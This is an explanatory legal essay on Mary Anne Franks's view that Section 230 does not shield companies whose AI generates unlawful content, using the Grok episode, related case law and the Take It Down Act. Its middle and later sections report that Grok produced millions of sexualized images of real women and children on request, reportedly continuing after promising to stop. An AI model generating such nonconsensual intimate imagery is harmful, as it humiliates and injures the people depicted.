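# Mary Anne Franks on Section 230 and Generative AI

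## What Section 230 says and how Franks reads it

Section 230, a US federal law passed in 1996, limits when people can sue an online service over something another person posted there. Social media companies, search engines and web hosts rely on it, and it often ends a lawsuit before anyone has gathered evidence. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers the text and images that AI models generate. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, argues that it does not protect a company whose AI helps create the unlawful content.

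Franks teaches at George Washington University. Since 2018 she has also been president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which works against online abuse. Much of her work concerns nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning real or fabricated sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person they depict. She was publishing on Section 230 by 2013, and most of her arguments about it concern ordinary websites.

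### The words of the statute

Two provisions of the U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* matter most. Under subsection (c)(1), a court may not treat an online service (the statute's term is "interactive computer service") or its users as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider." Subsection (c)(2) shields a service that acts voluntarily and "in good faith to restrict access to" material it considers obscene, harassing, excessively violent "or otherwise objectionable," even if the Constitution protects that material. Congress put both provisions under a heading that refers to "'Good Samaritan' blocking and screening of offensive material."

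An information content provider is any person or company "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of a piece of online information. Subsection (c)(1) covers only what *another* such provider supplied, and the same company can be the host of one item and the author of the next. The Congressional Research Service's overview, *Section 230* (2024), says, for example, that (c)(1) would not block a defamation suit over a label that a social network attaches to a user's post. The dispute over AI starts with the phrase "in whole or in part." Courts apply this phrase through the material contribution test, considering whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful.

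Section 230 does not impair the enforcement of federal criminal law. It also does not affect intellectual property law, certain communications privacy laws or, since 2018, some sex trafficking claims. State law applies only where it is consistent with Section 230, so a state legislature cannot get around the protection by creating new liability. One reason Franks wants Congress to write new federal crimes for abuses such as deepfakes is that federal prosecutions can go ahead whether or not Congress reforms Section 230.

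### From Prodigy to *Zeran*

Section 230 came out of two defamation cases. At common law, a publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for a libel it repeats as if it had made the statement first. A distributor, such as a bookstore or newsstand, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory. In 1991, a federal court treated CompuServe, an early online service that did not screen its forums, as a distributor. In 1995, a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy ran filtering software and had "Board Leaders" who deleted messages that broke its guidelines. A cautious company would have concluded that moderating was riskier than not moderating. Representative Christopher Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward," and he and Ron Wyden sponsored the provision that became Section 230. The conference report lists overruling the Prodigy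 decision as one of the provision's specific purposes.

Franks and the courts agree on that history but disagree about how far Congress went in fixing the problem. A case decided the year after the law passed settled the question for most judges.

In April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on America Online for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at a Seattle number. The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement. He complained to America Online, and an employee promised to remove the post, but new ones kept appearing. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued the company for negligence, arguing that once he reported the hoax, it had a duty to remove the posts promptly, warn its users and screen for repeats.

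Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997), in *Kenneth M. Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated*, ruled against Zeran, reading (c)(1) as "a federal immunity to any cause of action" that would make a service liable for information from a third-party user. The immunity covered a publisher's "traditional editorial functions," including decisions to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content. Zeran also argued that the statute mentions only publishers, so America Online could still be liable as a distributor because it had notice. Wilkinson answered that a distributor is one kind of publisher, since defamation requires publication and failing to remove another person's statement counts as publication. On this view, the notice requirement only sets a different standard of fault for distributors within the larger class of publishers.

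Other federal appeals courts largely adopted this reasoning and extended it well beyond defamation, to claims about housing discrimination, sex trafficking and terrorism. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts now hold that (c)(1) bars a suit only if the defendant is a provider or user of an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from another information content provider. Franks's long-running disagreement with the courts is mostly about the second condition. Whether an AI company is an author of what its model produces falls under the third condition, so a judge could think *Zeran* entirely correct and still agree with her about AI.

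### The Good Samaritan reading

Franks states her position most fully in the *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, submitted for a House hearing in April 2024. She begins with rescue law. An American bystander generally has no duty to help an injured stranger, but one who does help takes on a duty of care and may have to pay damages if the rescue goes badly. Every state has passed a "Good Samaritan" statute to remove that liability. Franks reads Section 230 as the same kind of law for the internet, relying on the heading, the conference report and the policy statements in the statute's text.

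From there she treats (c)(2) as the core of the statute. It protects a service only if the service has taken some action, voluntarily and in good faith. A service that ignores harmful material, or makes money from it, has not met these conditions.

Franks therefore reads subsection (c)(1) much more narrowly than the court in *Zeran* did. She points out that the provision never mentions immunity, and that "publisher" and "speaker" are terms from defamation law, under which a person who repeats a libel is liable for it like the original author. She concludes that (c)(1) blocks only suits for defamation or comparable claims, such as false-light invasion of privacy, against a service that only provided access to someone else's words. On her reading, it would not block suits over illegal gun sales or defective products.

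Franks argues that even for speech claims, Section 230 leaves distributor liability in place. Congress knew that the common law distinguished publishers from distributors but named only publishers, and she presumes it left out distributors on purpose. On her reading, a service that knew or should have known about a defamatory post could be sued for leaving it up. Zeran made the same argument in his own case and lost.

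Franks's reading is not very strong on precedent. According to a commentator quoted by the Congressional Research Service, every federal circuit to consider *Zeran*'s rule against distributor liability had applied it. But Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2020 that (c)(1) might not limit distributor liability at all, and two appellate judges have questioned *Zeran*'s broad view of what publishing covers. In 2022 the Fourth Circuit, which decided *Zeran*, held in *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* that a claim treats a service as a publisher only if the claim depends on the information's content being improper. Franks cites *Henderson*, which supports her view of which claims (c)(1) covers. But the decision did not change *Zeran*'s ruling on distributor liability, and several courts elsewhere have declined to follow it.

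Judge Frank Easterbrook's reasoning in a 2003 case also supports Franks's argument from purpose. He wrote that if services are protected from liability whether or not they take precautions, and precautions cost money, they "may be expected to take the do-nothing option." Franks concludes that the courts have turned a Good Samaritan law into a "Bad Samaritan" one. Their reading has also produced what economists call moral hazard, in which people take more risks because someone else bears the consequences.

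Franks's reading is hard to square with the text, because (c)(1) contains no good-faith condition, though Congress wrote one into (c)(2). Her argument from purpose can also be answered. The Prodigy ruling had made moderation legally dangerous, and immunity for everyone removes that danger, even if it adds no reward for moderating. Congress's stated policy was to "remove disincentives" for filtering technology, which fits *Zeran* reasonably well. Franks needs the stronger claim that Congress meant to reward only the services that try to moderate, and she bases it more on the heading and the Good Samaritan analogy than on the words of (c)(1).

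### *Gonzalez v. Google*

The Supreme Court had its first chance to choose between these readings in 2023. ISIS killed Nohemi Gonzalez in the Paris attacks of November 2015, and her family sued Google, which owns YouTube, alleging that YouTube had hosted ISIS recruitment videos and that its algorithms had promoted them to users. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, which filed a brief in the case, stresses in *CGO Amicus Curiae Brief Filed in Gonzalez v. Google LLC* that there was no evidence the attackers had used YouTube for planning or recruitment. Two of the three judges on the Ninth Circuit panel held that Section 230 barred the claims about recommendations, in part because Google's algorithms treated terrorist videos the same as any others. The Supreme Court was asked to decide whether (c)(1) protects a service when it makes targeted recommendations of other people's content.

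Two weeks after the oral argument, Franks (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, told a Senate subcommittee that she rejected two popular positions, that targeted algorithms should never qualify for protection, as some critics of the industry wanted, and that they should always qualify, as its supporters wanted. She noted that algorithms are among the best tools a platform has for restricting harmful content, and that the law exists to protect such efforts. Google had allegedly done the opposite by amplifying access to terrorist propaganda, so she thought it should not receive immunity.

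So Franks's test depends on what the algorithm did with the material. It makes finer distinctions than a flat rule, but it would be awkward to apply. A ranking system that moves one video up moves others down, and one system may suppress some propaganda while recommending the rest. The distinction between amplifying and restricting also comes from (c)(2) and the heading, not from (c)(1).

In January 2023, a group of internet law scholars, including Enrique Armijo, Jane Bambauer and Hannah Bloch-Wehba, filed a brief supporting Google. Their argument, in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Internet Law Scholars to US Supreme Court*, rests on the statute's definitions. The services Congress covered include those whose software will "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content," and the scholars argue that recommending a video is picking it. The definition shows that Congress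 expected covered services to select content, but it may not settle the case, because it answers the first of the courts' three questions and the dispute was about the other two.

The scholars agreed with *Zeran* on distributors. They argued that the common law held a distributor liable only when a court could treat it as the publisher, and that (c)(1) forbids that treatment. They added that Congress knows how to write notice-based liability when it wants it. The 1998 copyright statute has a detailed notice-and-takedown procedure with safeguards, and Section 230 has nothing like it. They also noted that (c)(1) protects users in the same words as companies, so a theory that exposes YouTube to liability for recommending a video also exposes a person who shares one. Franks's reading similarly exposes anyone who passes on a post knowing it to be defamatory.

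The Court adopted none of these readings. On May 18, 2023, the justices ruled unanimously in a companion case that the family of another ISIS victim could not sue Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism (Howe, 2023, *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*). They then decided *Gonzalez* in a short unsigned opinion. Its key point, quoted in Fisher's (2023) encyclopedia entry *Gonzalez v. Google*, was that the complaint "states little if any claim" regardless of Section 230. The justices vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back without interpreting Section 230. Franks told the House the next year that they had missed a chance to correct the lower courts, and she asked Congress to amend the law instead.

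### Losing immunity and being liable

Franks disputes the warning, often made by defenders of the current law, that any cut to Section 230 would make platforms responsible for everything their users post. She argues that "the absence of immunity is not the same thing as the presence of liability." She gives the example of a bystander at a robbery, who gets no Good Samaritan protection for doing nothing but is still not guilty of the robbery. If the bystander photographs the victim and sells the pictures, however, that is harmful conduct, and the bystander could be sued for it.

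She is plainly right about this under the law, and the companion case to *Gonzalez* supports her. The companies won that case without Section 230 because the plaintiffs could not show that the companies had aided terrorism, but only after it reached the Supreme Court. Much of immunity's value to a company is that it ends cases early. Franks sees that as a drawback, because a plaintiff whose case ends early never gets discovery, the stage at which a company has to hand over its internal records.

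The better objection is about the threat of being sued, regardless of who would win. Wilkinson explained in *Zeran* that if notice created liability, anyone could complain about any message, and the service would have to investigate, make a legal judgment and decide quickly. Only leaving the post up could bring a lawsuit, so services would have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification," defamatory or not. A group of technologists made a related point about recommendations in *Gonzalez*, warning that without the shield, providers would limit speech for fear of liability, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors Gonzalez v. Google amicus brief*.

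Franks first replies with Justice Elena Kagan's question from the oral argument: every other industry has to bear the costs of its conduct, so "why is it that the tech industry gets a pass?" People sue carmakers and hospitals, yet companies still make cars and surgeons still operate. She answers the objection that the internet deals in speech by saying that courts have applied Section 230 to much that is not speech, including illegal gun sales. She adds that other speech businesses face liability, including universities, book publishers, book distributors, newspapers and television companies. Her examples in 2023 were Sarah Palin's defamation suit against the New York Times and Dominion Voting Systems' then-pending one against Fox. Neither the newspaper nor the television industry had collapsed, she said, or retreated into "only anodyne, non-controversial speech."

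This counters the claim that liability destroys speech industries. It is a weaker reply to Wilkinson, who accepted that notice liability might be feasible for a print publisher and based his argument on the number of posts. A newspaper chooses what it prints and has its own reasons to defend a story, whereas a platform carries millions of posts by strangers and loses almost nothing by removing any one of them. Book distributors are a closer comparison, since they handle other people's work and can be liable for it once notified, but they deal with far fewer items and complaints.

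Franks says that some proposals to change Section 230 are attacks on the First Amendment, and she defends a platform's right to label, remove or refuse to host posts. She also argues that the present system silences people. Targets of abuse close their accounts, journalists avoid subjects, and some people decide not to run for office. Her House testimony cites research on how online abuse suppresses expression, but she does not estimate in either testimony how much lawful speech would be removed if a complaint were enough to expose a service to a suit.

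## Is AI output someone else's content?

The videos in *Gonzalez* came from ISIS, and the dispute was over what YouTube did with them. In 2026 Franks commented on a different kind of case, in which a company's own software had produced images.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis, in sexual poses or with no clothes. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X. Grok posted the altered images publicly in replies from its own X account.

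Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to classify each image as sexual or not. Reviewers then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women.

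The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It judged about 65 percent of them sexualized, which would mean just over three million sexualized images of men, women or children across the whole period. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, and the group estimated from this that there were more than 23,000 in all. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) separately examined more than 20,000 Grok images and found people in minimal attire in 53 percent of them.

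None of these figures is a count of unlawful images. The nonprofit treated underwear and swimwear as sexual, and an image's legality can depend on consent, which nobody can determine from the picture.

Musk put the responsibility on users, posting on January 3 that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content," according to Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass*. If prompting Grok were the same as uploading a picture, xAI would have a good claim to Section 230 protection as the host of someone else's content.

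### Franks's argument

Franks rejected that view in an interview for The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm*. She granted that one could call the image a combination of the user's prompt and the AI's product. But a company loses Section 230, she said, if there is "some kind of contribution or development of the content," and she thought Grok "easily" met that standard. (The article also calls Grok a "co-creator," but that is the reporter's word.) Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

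1. Subsection (c)(1) protects a company only against claims over information that *another* information content provider supplied.
2. A company is itself an information content provider if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.
3. When Grok turns a photo and a prompt into a sexual image, it contributes at least part of that image.
4. So Section 230 does not protect xAI, which runs Grok, against claims over the image.

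The statute's text limits protection to other people's information, and both sides accept that limit. Franks's argument also assumes, without saying so, that Grok's contribution counts as xAI's. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* raises the possibility that the chatbot is "another" provider in its own right and xAI merely the host. It quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh's objection that this would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone." The statute also defines a provider as a "person or entity," and software is ordinarily neither. The two remaining disputes are over how much a company must contribute to lose that protection and whether an AI model contributes that much.

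### How much contribution is enough

A platform does not lose Section 230 protection for every contribution it makes to users' content. In the leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (9th Cir. 2008), a site that matched people looking for shared housing made each user answer questions that the plaintiffs said were discriminatory. It also offered an open "Additional Comments" box. Villanueva (2026) explains in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’* that the court denied protection for the required answers but kept it for the comments box, because the box's generic prompt did not push anyone toward illegal content. A user could still write something just as discriminatory there, but the discrimination would come from the user alone.

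Under the material contribution test, a website does not become the developer of content by improving or rearranging it in a general way. It must contribute to what makes the content illegal.

The Fourth Circuit applied the same idea in *Henderson*, a 2022 case against a company that sold background reports. The records came from public sources, but the plaintiffs alleged that the company's own processing had produced the inaccuracies, and the court held that Section 230 did not bar their claims. The ruling is useful to anyone suing an AI company because it means a defendant can be responsible for what its processing adds, even if it starts entirely from other people's information.

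Compared with these cases, "some kind of contribution" is too loose. Suppose a service accurately translates a defamatory post from Spanish into English. Its software picks every English word, which is some contribution, but the accusation came from whoever wrote the post. Franks's wording would deny the service protection that it should keep under *Roommates.com*. She was speaking to a journalist and may not have meant to state the whole test.

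The statute's text offers an argument for her looser version. It covers "creation or development," and the Ninth Circuit worked out its test to define development. Jennifer Bennett, the lawyer who won *Henderson*, testified at the same March 2023 Senate hearing as Franks. She said that a company is responsible, and so loses protection, if it either created the content or materially contributed to what is unlawful about it (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). If a model's output is the company's creation, nobody has to trace where the illegality came from. But the translation example suggests that this argument would make companies responsible for too much, at least when the output closely follows what a user supplied.

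### What Franks said in 2023

Franks had her own doubts about the test. At that hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked her whether material contribution was a sufficient standard or the statute needed a different one. She answered that it would be useful "if we had agreement about what it meant," but she saw a lot of uncertainty about how to apply it and thought it would be difficult to write into law. She preferred a deliberate indifference standard, under which a service would lose protection if it knew of unlawful content and failed to respond.

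Blumenthal later brought up ChatGPT and asked the witnesses whether AI posed a distinct threat or was part of the general problem with algorithms. Franks said she was not "an AI expert by any means." She wanted to talk about the incentives Section 230 creates rather than sort harms by whether an algorithm or an AI had caused them.

This mostly doesn't conflict with what she said about Grok. In 2023 she was advising Congress on how to change the law, and in 2026 she was applying the existing law, using its general definition and no special rule for AI. Still, if nobody agrees on what counts as a material contribution, it is a little odd to say that Grok makes one "easily." She most likely thinks the test is unclear in borderline cases but clear for a machine that draws a naked body. If so, we can't infer much from her confidence about Grok about how she would view a chatbot that summarizes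 the news.

Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on image analysis and deepfakes, gave a much broader answer to Blumenthal's question. He said that if platforms start generating content with AI systems, "there's no immunity," and that "this is not third party content." A judge could easily apply Farid's rule by checking whether an AI system had produced the output. But the rule would also remove protection from the accurate translation and from a chatbot that only quotes a web page. Franks's argument fits the statute better because it depends on what the company contributed.

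### One photo and one word

A user on X might give Grok a photo of a clothed woman and type "undress." The instruction comes from the user, as does the photo, unless the user copied it from the woman's account, in which case it comes from her. The model generates the naked body from patterns it learned in training, because neither the photo nor the instruction shows what to draw. Grok's account then posts the image publicly.

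The user is plainly responsible for part of this. But the statute allows for more than one creator, and xAI's part is the one that turns a lawful photo into an unlawful image. So Franks's conclusion holds here even under the stricter test. A Minnesota law passed in 2026 to ban such tools describes the same addition. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes its definition of "nudify," which covers realistic images showing an intimate part "not depicted in an original unaltered image." (The law is on hold after a federal appeals court sided with xAI, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.)

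xAI's best reply is that Grok is a tool, like a photo editor, and that the person using a tool is the author of what it makes. This argument works when the user paints the body by hand, but it is much weaker when the user types one word and the software decides everything about how the body looks.

The public post has limited bearing on this question, because xAI would have contributed just as much to the image if the user had made it privately in Grok's app, though a victim might then have fewer grounds to sue. If the user had instead made the image with another company's tool and uploaded it to X, X would be hosting third-party content, which is where Villanueva thinks its claim to immunity is strongest.

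Text outputs divide in a similar way. Suppose a search engine shows a snippet that calls a man a thief, and the accusation is copied from a web page. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 covered Google's automatically generated snippets because they came entirely from the pages in the results.

If a chatbot summarizes the page and falsely adds that the man went to prison, which the page never mentioned, Section 230 probably doesn't protect the company. The company's own processing created the falsehood, as the plaintiffs alleged had happened in *Henderson*. In a July 2026 Techdirt post, Glyn Moody describes a similar case that a Munich court decided under German law. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely tied two publishers to scams after mixing them up with other companies. The court held that the overview was Google's own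 content. The ruling doesn't bind American judges interpreting Section 230, but it shows how one court distinguished a summary from a list of links.

Finally, suppose a user types a libel and tells the chatbot to repeat it word for word. The software produces the text, but everything defamatory in it came from the user. As with the "Additional Comments" box, Section 230 should protect the company, at least against a suit over that reply.

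Most prompts fall between dictating a libel and typing "undress." A federal judge in California considered an in-between case in March 2026, *Bouck v. Meta*, in which investors alleged that scammers had used Meta's AI advertising tool to write fraudulent ads. The tool needed "inspiration from the scammers," the judge wrote, "but that language is still the creation of Meta." Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) suggests the decision can be read to mean that Section 230 covers output that replicates existing material verbatim, but not anything new. But as Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out, the judge was taking the investors' allegations as true and made no findings about what the tool actually wrote.

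### The case for protection

Jess Miers argued the opposite in a 2023 Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She began with *Roommates.com*, where the court said that ordinary search engines keep their protection and that a website may offer neutral tools without becoming responsible for how people use them. She also cited *Kimzey v. Yelp*, which distinguishes taking the steps needed to display content from being responsible for what makes it illegal.

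Miers then argued that ChatGPT is such a tool. It predicts a reasonable continuation of a text from its training data, which other people wrote, and it produces nothing until a user prompts it. In her view, everything in the output therefore comes from a third party, and rearranging it is no different from what Google does with snippets. Another court had protected autocomplete, reasoning that a suggested search term shows only that other websites and users have connected a name with that term. Miers added that ChatGPT does not encourage unlawful requests and that its maker, OpenAI, had built guardrails against them. She accepted that a company that hard-coded unlawful answers would probably lose its protection.

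She also argued on practical grounds that small developers could not afford the lawsuits. A company would have to anticipate every harmful query, and people could bait a chatbot into defaming them and then sue, which would make it "their very own personal perpetual litigation machine." She added that companies might even drop their guardrails. That last worry is hard to follow, because Prodigy's moderation created its legal risk, whereas a chatbot's guardrails reduce the number of unlawful outputs anyone could sue over.

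Comparing generative AI to search or autocomplete works when the output repeats a source, but not when it makes a claim that no source made. If a chatbot invents a crime, its answer is not evidence that anyone had connected the person with that crime. Similarly, an image model may have learned from pictures of many bodies, but the body it generates under a particular woman's face does not appear in any of those pictures.

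Miers seems to recognize this difficulty. In a reply to a reader's comment on the article, she wrote that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and that she would put more weight on the user as the creator. But the statute withholds protection from anyone responsible "in part," so her argument works only if the user is the sole creator. That is true of the dictated libel but not of the "undress" example. Her account of ChatGPT also fits Grok poorly. Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* notes that Grok openly advertised that it would do things other chatbots refuse to do, such as making sexualized images.

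Miers has since changed her mind. Now a law professor at the University of Akron, she told Reason that chatbots do more than remix other people's content and that their providers are "at least partial 'creators'" of what they generate, which puts them outside Section 230. She still thinks liability is hard to justify when a company has built reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them, and she expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

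A gap in the present law is that (c)(1) does not protect a company that contributed to the unlawful part of an image, however hard it tried to prevent the image. Franks could answer that a company without immunity is not necessarily liable, and that a court could consider its safeguards later in the case. The deliberate indifference standard she wants would let a court consider them earlier, when deciding whether the company keeps its protection.

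### Positions in between, and the law's sponsors

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supports Section 230, accepts in *Generative AI and Section 230* that the law protects a company whose AI "simply aggregates existing information," even if that information is defamatory, but not one whose AI fabricates harmful content. EFF sees a large gray area where user and machine both shape the output, and it wants courts to work through these cases before Congress legislates. A naked body that no photograph showed seems to be fabricated, so EFF's approach probably gives the same answer as Franks's on Grok. They would be more likely to disagree about text that both user and machine shaped, where "some kind of contribution" would be enough for Franks to deny protection, while EFF would also ask what made the text harmful.

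The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether Section 230 applies to generative AI, though Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned whether it does during the oral argument in *Gonzalez*, as Techdirt recounts. In *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring still called it "an issue of first impression" whether companies can use Section 230 as a defense for AI products that evaluate, transform or summarize content.

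Both sponsors of Section 230 have said that it does not cover what chatbots generate. In May 2023, Christopher Cox was asked about a case in which ChatGPT had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. He said in Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023) that Section 230 "clearly would not protect that" because the computer was creating original content. Ron Wyden, now a senator, told Gizmodo in January 2026 that AI chatbots "are not protected by Section 230 for content they generate."

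Courts give little weight to what a law's sponsors say about it decades later, and neither man addressed the harder mixed cases. But in the same interview, Cox said that Section 230 has worked well overall and warned that if platforms had to answer for the truth of every post, much information would never appear online. His agreement with Franks about AI evidently does not depend on her Good Samaritan reading of the statute.

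## Who is liable for sexual deepfakes if Section 230 does not apply

Without Section 230, a company loses a defense, but a woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake still needs a cause of action, meaning a legal rule that makes the defendant's conduct wrongful and entitles her to a remedy. She also has to decide whom to sue, since several people and companies may have been involved.

### The possible defendants

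Franks applied her argument about contribution only to Grok, so most of this table is inference from her reasoning and from the statute.

| Possible defendant | Its part in the image | Does her argument reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Supplies the photo and the prompt | No need: Section 230 does not cover what people create themselves |
| The company that deploys the model, such as xAI with Grok | Runs the software that draws the body | Yes, directly |
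| The maker of a "nudify" app | Runs software meant for undressing people in photos | Yes, directly |
| The developer of a model that others run | Trains and releases the model | Unclear |
| The platform that hosts an uploaded deepfake | Stores and displays it | No |

xAI is an unusual defendant because it developed the model, ran the chatbot and owned the platform where the images appeared. Often these are separate companies. A nudify app may run on a model that somebody else trained, but the app's maker still operates the software that draws the body, so Franks's argument applies to it at least as well as to xAI.

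The liability of the model's developer is harder to determine. Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, releases open-weight models. WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* explains that users can remove the restrictions and that the company generally never sees their prompts. Stability AI helped determine what its models can draw, but it did not choose any particular image. A court would have to decide whether that amounts to developing the image. The company might also struggle to claim Section 230 protection, because the law protects online services and their users, and a company that publishes a file for others to run is arguably neither.

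Franks's argument about Grok does not apply to a platform that merely hosts a deepfake made elsewhere, because the image is third-party content. Under *Zeran*, the platform keeps its Section 230 protection even after the victim complains. Holding that platform liable would require Franks's deliberate indifference standard, which Congress has not adopted.

The user is legally the easiest person to hold liable. According to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026), xAI sued a South Carolina man in July 2026 for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. It was the company's first such case. But victims can't always identify the user or collect damages. WHYY describes a case in which a Wyoming woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single childhood photo of her. He died two days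 after police searched his devices and charged him.

### Privacy and falsity

Laws against nonconsensual intimate imagery developed in response to real pictures and are usually based on privacy. The SHIELD Act, a federal bill that Franks mainly drafted, is one example. As Franks described it in 2023, the bill would punish anyone who knowingly distributes, or threatens to distribute, private, sexually explicit material of a person. The distributor would have to know or recklessly disregard that the person did not consent and reasonably expected privacy. Someone who reasonably believes that the image touches a matter of public concern would not be committing a crime.

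Liability for disclosing private information fits sexual deepfakes badly. The body in the fabricated image is not the woman's, so the image discloses nothing private about her. "When it comes to false information, we need a different theory," Franks told The Politic.

Defamation is the nearest existing theory. It requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, so it can apply when viewers believe the picture is real. But Grok often posted its images directly under a request to undress a woman, so anyone reading the exchange could tell they were fake. Although the woman may feel just as humiliated, she would have trouble proving that the post stated a fact about her. The Politic reports that in a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, students, parents and teachers said fabricated and authentic intimate images did similarly serious harm, so deception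 doesn't seem to account for all of the harm.

Franks also makes a civil rights argument, comparing online sexual abuse to the pornographic pictures that men put up in offices to make women leave. Such a picture can be harassment whether or not anyone believes it is real. But workplace harassment law mostly applies to employers, so legislators would have to write an equivalent rule for strangers and AI companies.

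### Franks's definition of a digital forgery

In her 2023 Senate testimony, Franks asked Congress to make digital forgeries a crime and proposed a definition with these elements:

1. The material is audiovisual.
2. Someone created it or materially altered it.
3. It would "falsely appear to a reasonable observer to be an actual record."
4. What it appears to record is a person's actual speech, conduct, appearance or absence.
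5. Someone creates, distributes or reproduces it with a culpable state of mind. That can be intent to do serious harm, reckless disregard for whether the person falsely depicted will suffer serious harm, or intent to incite violence or interfere with official proceedings.

A digital forgery does not have to be sexual. It could be a fake recording of a judge taking a bribe, or a video edited to remove someone from a meeting. When Franks testified about government censorship in March 2025, she used the narrower phrase "sexually explicit digital forgeries" for what people often call deepfake porn.

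A user who has Grok undress a stranger is probably at least reckless about harming her. The third element is harder to establish, because a reasonable observer who sees the request above the image knows that it is not an actual record. Someone who saves the image and reposts it without the request, however, could fool the people who see it. Franks's definition might therefore cover the person who reposts the image more easily than the user who requested it. It would also be hard to apply to xAI, because a prosecutor would need evidence of what people at the company knew and disregarded.

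Franks favors federal criminal law partly because Section 230 does not block federal prosecutions. But federal prosecutors decide which cases to bring, and a conviction under such a law does not necessarily entitle the victim to damages.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, contains much of what Franks wanted. The Politic traces the Act to a model criminal statute she drafted in 2013. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online, real or digitally forged, without that person's consent.

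The Act treats real images and forgeries differently, much as Franks does. For a real image of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher knew or should have known that the person reasonably expected privacy. For a forgery they don't have to show this, but they must show that a reasonable person could not distinguish the image from an authentic picture. In both cases the publisher must have intended harm or caused it, and the image must not be a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a minor.

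The Act makes it an offense to publish, or threaten to publish, a deepfake. Someone who makes a deepfake of an adult and keeps it private does not commit the offense, and a company does not commit it merely by supplying the tool. Grok is a less clear case because its own account posted the images. A prosecutor could argue that xAI published them, but would struggle to prove that it did so "knowingly" if no employee had looked at them. The Act covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so it does not apply to an ordinary bikini picture.

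Since May 2026, platforms that host user content have also had to accept removal requests. After a valid request, they have 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which applies to X as a host but does not stop a model from generating more images.

Franks's own organization, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, welcomed the new crime when Congress passed the bill but warned that people could easily misuse the removal procedure. The Act shields a platform that removes material in good faith, so the platform risks little by taking down a lawful picture. Wilkinson had the same worry about notice liability in *Zeran*.

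Franks objects more sharply to an exception for people who publish intimate images of themselves. Read literally, it lets a man post a sexual image showing him with a woman who never agreed to its publication, or edit himself into a fabricated one and post that. She told The Politic that she raised this repeatedly with the bill's sponsors, who promised to fix it and "just never did." Her objection is strong. The crime already requires publication without the depicted person's consent, so an adult who posts a picture showing only himself needs no exception. For adults, the exception matters mainly when somebody else is in the picture.

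### The suits against xAI

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on January 15, 2026. She alleges that Grok made sexual images of her, including one of her as a child in a string bikini, and that it made many more after promising to stop. In *Defective by Design*, Baldocchi focuses on her claim that Grok is a defective product. Under New York law, she would have to show that Grok's design was not reasonably safe and that the defect was a substantial factor in her injury. A jury would weigh the product's usefulness against its risks.

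This theory could get around Section 230 in two ways. First, St. Clair argues in the complaint that what Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation," according to The Verge Today. This is a stronger form of Franks's argument, which requires only that the company contributed to the content. Second, a design claim concerns how xAI built Grok, so St. Clair can argue that the claim does not treat xAI as a publisher.

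Product liability is still an imperfect fit because it developed largely around physical injuries from physical goods. A court may doubt that a chatbot's answer is a product or that humiliation is an injury the doctrine covers. The plaintiffs have better evidence that a safer design was possible. WHYY reports that Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused the prompt "put her in a bikini" when NPR tested them in July 2026, although both companies' 2025 updates had allowed such edits.

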